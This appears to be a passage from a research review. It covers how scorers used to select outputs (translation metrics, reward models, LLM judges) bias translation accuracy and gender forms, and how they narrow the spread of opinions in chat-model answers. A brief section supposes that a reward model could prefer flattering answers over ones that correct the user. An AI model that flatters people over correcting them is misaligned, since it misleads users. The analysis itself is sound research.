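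Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX favours such errors because it compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source. A fluent invention that appears in many samples would then score well because it matches its own repetitions. This can't be the whole explanation. The MetricX scores in the table compare each translation with a human reference, and the wrong translation still scored best. Reranking with MetricX-QE, which uses the source and not the other samples, raised accuracy errors in the Chinese reviews almost as much, from 1.23 to 2.20.

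Their correlations also suggest that the problem comes more from the metric than from the pool. In five of the six language pairs, MetricX scores correlated slightly better with the raters' scores when MetricX compared translations with the 128 samples than with the human reference. These correlations cover only translations that some method had picked, so they may not hold for the pool as a whole.

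The example also shows the limits of human ratings. The rater gave 5 points for accuracy to another method's translation, in which the item "is not yet ready", but none to the almost identical "not ready yet" version. Only one rater judged each translation, so Kovacs and colleagues could not measure how often a second rater would have disagreed. Averaging over 400 passages reduces this noise, but the result for any single sentence is uncertain.

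### Combining metrics

If metrics make different mistakes, a system can require a translation to do well on several of them. The most successful method in the human evaluation ranks all 128 candidates separately under each metric and returns the one with the best average rank. With five metrics, for example, a mistranslation that two rank 1st and three rank 60th has an average rank of 36.4, so it loses to a sound translation that all five rank 10th.

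The best ensemble used metrics licensed for commercial use, including neural metrics and ones that count shared words or characters. Over all six language pairs combined, raters found significantly fewer errors in its choices than in greedy translations. For the sentence about the seller, it returned a clumsy but accurate translation. On Chinese news, however, it did worse than greedy decoding, with an error score of 3.90 against 3.56.

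Averaging ranks also prevents a metric whose scores vary widely from dominating the others, as it could in an average of raw scores. An ensemble takes more computation, however, because MBR selection compares every pair of candidates and the ensemble repeats this for each metric. To reduce this computation, Kovacs and colleagues also tested a method that uses quality estimation to cut the pool to 32 candidates and applies MBR selection only to those.

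Selecting translations with BLEURT alone succeeded in 2021, but selecting with single metrics failed three years later. Kovacs and colleagues point out that the baseline had improved. In the earlier English-to-German test, a human translation had far fewer errors than beam search (0.39 points against 2.03). Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent and beat the human references in all six language pairs, so selection could no longer improve fluency enough to hide the harm to accuracy.

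The bell-curve example of the winner's curse illustrates the size of this effect. If the standard deviation of translation quality in the pool halves while the metric's errors stay the same, the gain from choosing the best of 100 over an ordinary sample falls from 1.77 to 0.56. Selection then produces worse translations than greedy decoding if the greedy translation is more than 0.56 better than an ordinary sample.

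### When related metrics do the evaluating

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) define metric interference as the use of the same or related metrics for both development and evaluation. They measured how it distorts scores for individual sentences. They compared large and small versions of the translation model Tower-v2, both with greedy decoding. They also compared the small model with MBR selection by COMET to the same model with greedy decoding.

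From English to Chinese, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70 per cent of sentences in the first comparison and about 63 per cent in the second. In the second, COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly 33 per cent of sentences. When chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. In ordinary comparisons, people would prefer the higher-scoring system about 95 per cent of the time with a lead of that size.

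Selection with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in a similar way, though less strongly. Disagreement with chrF alone wouldn't prove COMET wrong, because chrF penalises good translations that use different words. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared COMET with human scores for systems from a public competition and found the same distortion.

That competition is the annual shared task of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. In 2024, a Tower-v2 system that used MBR selection with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but human raters did not rank it first in all 11.

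Using a metric to choose training data interferes less with evaluation than using it to choose translations. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, selected either at random or by a quality estimation metric. Models generally scored best on the metric that selected their data. But when CometKiwi selected the data, BLEU also rose, from 21.7 to 26.2, whereas MBR selection with neural metrics had lowered it. Filtering removed bad examples from a mixed collection, so much of the improvement was probably real. The metric doesn't choose the trained model's translations, so their quality depends on what the model learned.

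The researchers propose MintAdjust to correct the COMET scores of a system that uses COMET to select translations. It learns to predict COMET scores from the scores of other metrics, using only translations that COMET did not choose. It then predicts scores for the translations that COMET did choose. Suppose greedy translations with certain chrF and MetricX scores usually get 86 from COMET. If a selected translation has the same chrF and MetricX scores but gets 88 from COMET, MintAdjust gives it about 86.

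MintAdjust improved only slightly on COMET. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each method's comparisons of systems, and its confidence in those comparisons, matched those of human raters. A perfect match would score 1. Over all comparisons that involved the Tower system, COMET scored 0.8277 and MintAdjust 0.8278. Among the strongest systems, the scores were 0.678 and 0.685. Other combinations of input metrics raised MintAdjust's overall score to as high as 0.866, but the researchers identified them on the same test data, so that figure is probably too optimistic. The input metrics are also biased, because related metrics overrate COMET's choices too.

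Switching to another metric would not have helped on this test. XCOMET and MetricX matched the raters' judgments no better overall than COMET did, even though the Tower system had used COMET to choose its translations.

The organisers of WMT have come to rely more on human evaluation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use reranking or MBR selection, and say that the human ranking will replace it. Professional annotators marked translation errors for the official results, as Kocmi (2025) describes in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For the following year, WMT (2026) announced plans to have people evaluate every system and to stop using automatic scores to exclude weak ones.

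Competitors have moved from metrics to language models as judges. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), a model produces successive refinements of a translation. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes becomes the output. On the previous year's test set, this did clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and returning the one with the highest score.

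Using a language model as the judge also causes interference. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an open model built to evaluate text, to choose among Chinese-to-English translations. The average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

### Masculine and feminine forms

Translation is also one of the few areas where researchers have tested how selection changes a social trait. English often doesn't specify a person's gender where other languages require it. For example, "the academic" can become either a masculine or a feminine noun phrase in Italian.

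Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, audited 11 quality estimation metrics using human translations that differed only in gendered words. When the English source didn't indicate gender, most of the metrics scored the masculine version higher in most languages. Most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones. When the source did indicate gender, with a word such as "her", most of the metrics preferred the wrong gender more often for women than for men. CometKiwi 22 made 1.7 times as many such errors for women. The only exception was CometKiwi 23 XXL, the largest CometKiwi model, which made slightly fewer errors for women.

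The researchers then tested how reranking changes actual output. They used TowerInstruct, another translation model, to sample 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence into six languages, and chose among them with the two CometKiwi models. They counted how often the output used words found only in the masculine or only in the feminine human reference. A negative gap in the table means masculine words were more common. The quality columns give COMET scores against each reference.

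| Method | Gender gap | Quality, feminine reference | Quality, masculine reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | −45.67 | 86.73 | 88.45 |
| CometKiwi 22 | −46.84 | 87.66 | 89.39 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | −43.47 | 87.46 | 89.11 |

Zaranis and colleagues conclude that reranking with a biased metric amplifies gender bias, but the evidence is thin. CometKiwi 22 widened the gap by about 1 point, and CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it by about 2. The narrowing is surprising because the larger model had shown the stronger preference for masculine forms in the audit of ambiguous sentences, the type used in this test. As with Hahm and colleagues' planted keyword, an audit of matched pairs failed to predict the direction of change in the output. The feminine translations in the pools may have been better in other ways, or the difference between the two models may have been due to chance.

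The base distribution probably also limited the effect. If TowerInstruct nearly always translates "nurse" as feminine and "engineer" as masculine, reranking can hardly change either. The study compares reranking with greedy decoding, which takes the more probable form at each step and may itself have removed many feminine forms that ordinary sampling would produce. The study therefore doesn't measure the change from the base trait rate. The gains in quality may be partly metric bias, because they were measured with COMET, which is related to the CometKiwi metrics that chose the translations.

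The preference for masculine forms may have a larger effect in data filtering, where a filter keeps or rejects each text on its own score instead of comparing it with others. With CometKiwi 23 XXL and a typical threshold of 0.8, a filter would keep 75 per cent of the masculine Italian translations but only 63 per cent of the feminine ones, although the two translations in each pair had the same meaning. The texts left for training a model would then contain fewer feminine forms.

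Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, try to correct the scores. Language models detect words that affect gender, write masculine, feminine and neutral versions of the translation, and then judge the original with these versions in view. An ordinary quality estimation metric scores all the versions. The final score combines the two judgments:

$$q_{\text{final}} = w\,q_{\text{LLM}} + (1-w)\,q_{\text{metric}}, \qquad w = \frac{B}{1+B}$$

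For a sentence that leaves gender open, $B$ is five times the difference between the metric's highest and lowest scores for the versions. The more the metric's score depends on gender, the more weight the language model gets.

With CometKiwi 22 as the metric, the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores across six languages rose from 0.985 to 0.994, where 1 means equal treatment. The combined score also agreed better with human quality ratings of English-to-German translations. Neutral translations still scored below gendered ones, with ratios between 0.97 and 0.98.

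Bringing the scores closer together may not change which translation a system picks. Suppose the metric gives the masculine version 0.85 and the feminine one 0.83, with the neutral one in between. Then $B$ is 0.1 and $w$ is about 0.09. If the language model treats the two gendered versions alike, the gap between them is divided by $1+B$, which shrinks it from 0.020 to 0.018. This division never closes the gap, so the masculine version still ranks first.

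In the actual tests, the average gap shrank by more than half, so the language model must often have had more influence than in this example. When two candidates differ only in gender, even a small gap determines which one is chosen. But with a smaller gap, a feminine translation that is slightly better in some other respect can more easily be chosen. Jang and colleagues tested only the scores, not which translations a system would choose using them.

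### How metric bias differs from overoptimization

Metric bias and overoptimization both arise because selection favours answers that the scorer overrates. Metric bias requires only that the score rises more than quality does, whereas overoptimization means that quality falls as selection gets stronger. In the bell-curve example with independent errors, metric bias occurs at every n above 1, but overoptimization never does.

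Kovacs and colleagues always used 128 samples, so their study shows metric bias but not whether a pool of 16 would have produced better or worse translations. Quality may have peaked at a smaller pool size and then fallen, or it may never have risen above that of greedy decoding. Raters would need to judge the output at several pool sizes to settle this.

The available curves use metrics rather than human ratings. Freitag and colleagues found that BLEURT scores were still rising at 1,000 samples, but they had also used BLEURT to choose the translations. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew up to 1,024 translations of 960 English sentences into Spanish, Russian and German. With one of their models, about 60 per cent of sentences had achieved at least 95 per cent of their total gain by 128 samples, while many others kept improving. They measured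 these gains with COMET22, which was also the utility for MBR selection. For reranking they used a CometKiwi model, which is separate from COMET22 but related to it. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other measures.

Their curves do show that different sentences need different pool sizes. A pool of 128 may be far more than one sentence needs but too small for another, so raters' average verdict at n = 128 could combine sentences where selection had stopped helping with sentences where it was still helping. Gao and colleagues' curves average over prompts, so they could hide the same variation.

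Reranking by a direct score can also return a bizarre answer that MBR selection would reject, whereas MBR selection can favour a mistake that many samples share. In Kovacs and colleagues' evaluation, however, the two methods failed in much the same way, probably in part because their stronger model, sampled without very improbable tokens, produced few bizarre translations for MBR selection to reject.

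### How far the lesson carries to chat models

The finding about related metrics probably applies to chat models, because reward models share starting models and preference data just as translation metrics share architectures and ratings. If one reward model chooses an answer and a similar one evaluates it, their agreement is weak evidence that people would prefer the answer. The result with Prometheus 2 suggests that language model judges should be treated with the same caution. For example, Liu, Miao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check their edited reward models. It is a different kind of scorer from those models, but it may share some of their preferences.

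The split between accuracy and fluency may also appear when a reward model chooses the output. The model could score a smooth answer that flatters the user above an awkward one that corrects a mistake, and a rater who gave only an overall preference might not notice. Raters who marked false statements separately from style would be more likely to catch it. This is practical for factual questions, since raters can look up the answer. On a contested question, they could only record which side each answer takes, without counting either side as an error.

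Selection may also have more room to improve chat models' answers than it had with Gemini's translations. Answers to an open question vary more than translations of one sentence, so the best in a pool may be much better than a typical one. But this variety also gives a scorer more irrelevant differences to reward, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. The translation studies can't show which effect is larger.

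Ensembles are the most promising remedy to borrow, but they work only against mistakes that the scorers don't share. The ensemble rejected the translation with the error about the seller's stock because CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 ranked it lower than MetricX did. But most of the 11 metrics that Zaranis and colleagues audited gave masculine forms higher scores, and all six of Ghate and colleagues' scorers gave secular answers higher scores. If every scorer in an ensemble ranks one side of a question higher, averaging their ranks won't change that.

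## Measurements: what happens to minority answers

An ensemble of scorers still selects only one of the sampled answers to show the user. Whether minority views disappear as a result depends on how varied the samples were and on which answers other people get when they ask the same question.

### Three kinds of variety

Variety within a pool is how much the sampled answers to one prompt differ. A selection rule can't reduce it, because the model draws the pool before the rule acts, but training on the chosen answers can narrow later pools. Variety across repeated requests is how much the returned answers differ when many people ask the same thing, and selection can greatly reduce it. The match to public opinion compares the share of returned answers that express each view with the share of people who hold it. Selection can make this match better or worse.

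In the earlier example, the model opposes compulsory voting in 40 per cent of its answers. Taking the majority answer from 25 samples lowers opposition to 15 per cent, and the chance that two people who ask get opposite answers falls from 48 to 26 per cent. This creates a gap of 25 percentage points between the answers and public opinion if 40 per cent of the public opposes compulsory voting, but closes a gap of the same size if 15 per cent does.

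Best-of-n can also increase variety across requests. If a model opposes the policy in 10 per cent of its answers and the scorer ranks opposition first, best-of-4 raises opposition to 34 per cent. The chance that two people get opposite answers then rises from 18 to 45 per cent. Wahi notes more generally that selection can change how concentrated a distribution is as well as its average.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sample 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, measure how much the answers to each prompt differ, and average the results. They do this separately for wording, meaning and logic (how often one answer contradicts another). With ordinary samples, the method measures variety within pools. It can also be applied to answers that a selection rule has returned, to measure variety across requests. They found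 that answers were much less varied after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after training on example answers alone.

### Voting by meaning

Majority voting is hard to apply to open questions, so Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, group whole answers instead. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector $e_i$, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering program starts with every answer on its own, repeatedly merges the two closest groups, and stops at the largest jump in distance between one merge and the next. The system then takes the largest group $C$ and returns the answer most similar to the rest of it:

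$$\arg\max_{i \in C} \sum_{j \in C} e_i \cdot e_j$$

This is MBR selection within the largest group. For mathematics, the program clusters the final answers and returns the most common answer in the largest cluster.

Ahmed and Elafifi tested the method on 50 mathematics problems, 80 questions with known answers at least a sentence long, and 120 open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice or creative writing. They used three small instruction-tuned models and pools of up to 64 answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the text answers from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over two runs, and for voting it gives the best result at any pool size.

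| Model | Open-ended, one sample | Open-ended, voting | Long-form, one sample | Long-form, voting | Mathematics, one sample | Mathematics, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.62 | 7.91 | 6.36 | 6.56 | 59% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.83 | 8.12 | 5.79 | 5.92 | 23% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.92 | 8.10 | 6.21 | 6.54 | 19% | 29% |

Voting added 10 to 29 percentage points in mathematics but at most 0.30 points on open-ended prompts. Reporting the best pool size probably inflates all these gains a little. On a larger set of 200 mathematics problems, the Qwen model gained 8.5 percentage points. In that model's main run on open-ended prompts, only the pool of 64 gave a gain clearly larger than chance.

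The answers in the open-ended pools were mostly alike, so voting could make little difference. For the Qwen model, the largest cluster held 97 per cent of the answers to the median prompt. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and varied only in the factors they listed.

The 97 per cent figure alone doesn't prove that the answers were alike. The clustering program looks for the largest jump relative to the other distances, so doubling every distance between answers would leave the clusters unchanged. A second test, which used a fixed distance threshold, is more convincing. It put all the answers to the median prompt in one cluster. But both tests compare whole texts, so answers that share a template count as the same even if they differ in substance. An answer in favour of buying the horse and one against could fall into one cluster. Ahmed and Elafifi therefore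 treat their figures as an upper limit on how concentrated the content is.

### The base model and the temperature test

To find out why the pools were so narrow, Ahmed and Elafifi compared the Qwen model with its pretrained version, which had no instruction tuning. The pretrained model's largest cluster held only 38 per cent of the answers to the median prompt. On 20 prompts, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters had pools as narrow as the smaller model's, which suggests that small size was not the cause.

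The contrast between 38 and 97 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of instruction tuning. The paper gives both figures for pools of eight answers, but a median of shares out of eight can't be 97 per cent, so that figure presumably comes from the 64-answer pools. On a separate set of 40 prompts, with eight answers from each model, the shares were 75 and 100 per cent. The pretrained model was also much less capable and ran without the chat format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

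Voting helped more when the sampled answers were more varied. On those 40 prompts, it raised the pretrained model's rating from 5.53 to 6.20, a larger gain than any instruction-tuned model made on open-ended prompts. But a single answer from the instruction-tuned model scored 7.75.

Raising the temperature is a more direct test, because it changes the variety of one model's answers. At temperature 1.5, single answers scored 0.81 points lower than at temperature 1. Voting recovered only about 0.17 points, which could be due to chance, so the voted answers were still 0.64 points below a single answer at temperature 1. The researchers also raised top-p from 0.95 to 0.98 at the higher temperature, which may account for some of the drop. They didn't test other ways to make the answers more varied, such as varying the prompt.

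### Narrowing inside the model

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured GPT-4o's answers without applying a selection rule. They asked the model to answer US survey questions as people with a given race, sex, age, education, income and party, and repeated each of 100 pairings of a persona and a question 50 times. In 57 of the pairings the model gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Each persona describes many people who would disagree with one another, even though any one of them might answer consistently.

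They then pooled 100 personas' answers to each question and compared them with the survey results. The total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey, averaged 0.46. Drawing the personas from people who had answered each question didn't eliminate the mismatch.

Instruction tuning appears to make models worse at giving answers in requested proportions. Jang and colleagues told models how often to give each option, for example A in 70 per cent of calls and B in 30 per cent, and measured the distance between the actual frequencies and those targets. The distance was greater in the instruction-tuned models than in the pretrained ones, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In OLMo-2, whose developers released the models from every training stage, the distance grew at each stage after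 pretraining.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked the newer Olmo 3 through its training stages on 15 tasks. The reasoning version kept 38 per cent of the pretrained model's variety of meaning, and the ordinary chat version kept 34 per cent. Most of the reasoning version's loss came when developers trained it on example answers from just two other models. On PRISM, which covers contested topics, the reasoning version lost 78 per cent.

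The measures of meaning and logic give conflicting results on PRISM, though. The reasoning version's answers had become much more alike in meaning, but pairs of them still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. A pool of answers with similar embeddings may therefore still contain opposing opinions. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected several real positions or incoherence.

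On tasks with checkable answers, part of the decline in variety was an improvement, because it came from producing fewer wrong answers. When only correct answers were counted, 83 per cent of the decline remained on a test of following instructions and 38 per cent on a programming test. Nobody can separate the decline this way on contested questions, because they have no agreed correct answer.

### Where selection removes the most

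Ahmed and Elafifi warn that on questions where reasonable people differ, returning the largest cluster systematically discards the minority view without any sign to the user. Their pools were too narrow for this to matter much, but they advise anyone working with varied pools to treat "the suppression of minority answers as the expected behaviour". Consensus selection further reduces the range of answers after instruction tuning has already narrowed what the model produces.

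How much selection further reduces minority answers depends on how common they still are after instruction tuning. Voting over 25 samples reduces a view from 30 per cent of answers to under 2 per cent, a loss of more than 28 percentage points. A view that appears in only 2 per cent of ordinary answers can lose at most 2 points, even if it almost disappears. A small average loss from selection may therefore mean that training had already removed most of the disagreement.

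In 57 of Jang and colleagues' 100 pairings, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time, so a selection rule would have had nothing to change. In another 23, a less common answer appeared in under a tenth of calls, and voting would almost always remove it. Only the remaining 20 had substantial disagreement, and the choice of rule would matter most in those.

### Returning several answers

A system can show several answers instead of choosing a single view, but taking the few that MBR selection ranks highest doesn't work, because answers close to the centre of the pool are also close to one another. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Jinnai, Honda and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the top four translations of a Russian headline about Ukrainian recruits differ in whether the number of recruits "is", "was" or "has been" announced and in the spelling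 of Donbas. According to *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (Jon, 2024), MBR selection also overuses common words, because translations with rare words resemble fewer of the other samples.

Jinnai and colleagues' remedy, diverse MBR, penalises similarity among the chosen answers. It looks for a set $H$ of $k$ answers that maximises

$$\sum_{h \in H} \hat{\mu}(h) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{h \in H}\,\sum_{h' \in H,\; h' \neq h} u(h,h')$$

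where $\hat{\mu}(h)$ is an answer's average similarity to the pool and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program adds one answer at a time. A second method, k-medoids, picks $k$ answers so that every sample in the pool is as similar as possible to one of them.

The table shows results for German-to-English translation with k = 4 and pools of 128. Quality is the BLEU score against a human translation. The last column is the BLEU score of the four outputs against one another, so a lower figure means more variety.

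| Method | Average quality | Quality of the best of the four | Overlap among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four by MBR | 35.2 | 39.2 | 75.1 |
| Diverse MBR, λ = 0.1 | 34.7 | 41.9 | 61.8 |
| Diverse MBR, λ = 0.3 | 32.0 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| Diverse MBR, λ = 0.5 | 25.8 | 39.9 | 22.8 |
| Diverse MBR, λ = 1.0 | 20.6 | 33.4 | 15.5 |
| k-medoids | 31.9 | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| Four ordinary samples | 27.1 | 38.1 | 34.1 |

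A moderate penalty nearly halves the overlap and lowers average quality by about 3 points. The best of the four translations improves, so a reader who can recognise it would benefit from the variety. With λ = 0.5 or more, average quality falls below that of ordinary samples. People did not rate any of these translations, and Jinnai and colleagues left open-ended text for later work.

On a contested question, these methods could select answers that differ in wording but not in opinion. Suppose that 90 per cent of a pool supports a policy, half in one style and half in another, with a similarity of 0.6 between the styles and 1 within each. The other 10 per cent opposes the policy and has no similarity to either style. If k-medoids must pick two answers, it picks one from each style of support, because the pool's average similarity to the nearest pick is then 0.90, compared with 0.82 for one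 supporting and one opposing answer. It would include an opposing answer only if opposition exceeded a sixth of the pool.

### Sampling among reward functions

Another approach is to stop using a single scorer for everyone. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models $r_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt,

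$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[\,r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\,]$$

equals the share of people who prefer $y$. (The bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.) If people split 70 to 30, a single reward model has to side with one group, and its squared error is at least 0.3², or 0.09. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can match the split exactly.

The training method requires the number of raters who preferred each answer, but not their identities. Each new reward model concentrates on the comparisons that the existing set gets most wrong. On four datasets, sets of two to four models were better calibrated than any single reward model could be.

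Halpern and colleagues propose fine-tuning one language model for each reward model and describe three ways to use the resulting language models. A system can show answers from all of them or combine those answers into one statement. It can pick the model that best fits a user's stated preference. It can also draw a model at random according to the weights, which preserves variety across requests, although each user still sees one answer.

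A developer could also draw a reward model at random for each request and use it for best-of-n, but this would help less if the sampled answers rarely included the minority view. Suppose 40 per cent of people oppose a policy, and the developer draws a reward model that ranks opposing answers first for 40 per cent of requests. If the language model opposes the policy in only 2 per cent of its answers, 28 per cent of pools of 16 contain an opposing answer, and the system returns an opposing answer to about 11 per cent of requests.

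Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee the right shares in larger pools either, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half the public ranks three answers in the order support, hedge, oppose, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair then splits evenly. Suppose also that there are two equally weighted reward models, one with the order hedge, support, oppose and the other with the order oppose, support, hedge. Together they also split every pair evenly, so they are perfectly calibrated on pairs. But best-of-n on a pool with all three answers would return the hedged answer half the time, although nobody ranks it first, and would never return the supporting answer.

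The researchers also prove that developers can remove extreme reward models from a set without losing much calibration. They count a reward model as extreme if it disagrees with people in general far more often than the best single model does. Removing these models protects users from views that almost everyone rejects, but could also remove a small group's consistent and reasonable preferences. For highly contested issues, the researchers suggest that a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, may be safer than reproducing the split in opinion.

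A vote among the reward models would bring back the problem of choosing one winner. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), juries of reward models represented values from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. On a question about gender equality, each century's jury chose a different answer from the others under all four voting rules tested. A jury that mixed the centuries chose one answer when the rule counted first places and another when it gave points for every rank.

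### Asking for the range of opinion

A model that repeatedly gives one answer may still contain information about the other answers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o in a single call what share of the public would choose each option, the distance from the survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.22. When each persona had to answer separately, varying the order of the options and the wording of the question cut the distance by 21 per cent.

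Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, have a model write several perspectives for each of many demographic groups in a country, then average the answer probabilities each perspective produces. They tested this method on 28,763 combinations of country and survey question. With four language models, the averages were 8 to 26 per cent closer to real opinion than the results of an earlier method that used one model per broad community.

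For multiple-choice opinions, a different prompt recovers some of the answers that ordinary sampling leaves out. These results suggest that Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion, that developers can't address the loss of variety at answering time alone, is too strong for such questions. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in free text, and the only change they made at answering time was to switch off the model's reasoning.

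But a method can move closer to a survey's results without capturing public opinion. If the public splits 60 to 40 and a model always gives the majority answer, the distance is 0.4. Flipping a coin would cut it to 0.1 without using information about the public. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues got slightly better results by weighting all groups equally than by weighting them by population, since equal weights could produce a flatter average.

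### Opinion before and after best-of-n

No published study appears to compare the spread of opinion in ordinary samples with the spread after best-of-n. Kirk and colleagues included best-of-16 in their experiments, but their measures compare texts and don't record which side each answer takes. Halpern and colleagues had each of their reward models rank 100 answers to 50 prompts, mostly on controversial or value-laden topics. They report how much the rankings differed, but not which opinions ranked highest. Elle compared reward models with survey respondents but didn't select any answers.

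Researchers could sample a few hundred answers to each of many survey questions, label the position each answer takes, and score them all with a reward model. Applying Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula to each position would give the full distribution after selection. Researchers could then compare this distribution with the ordinary samples and with the survey. At n = 16, 256 answers to a question provide about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. For an evenly divided question, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, so researchers could detect small shifts only by averaging over many questions.
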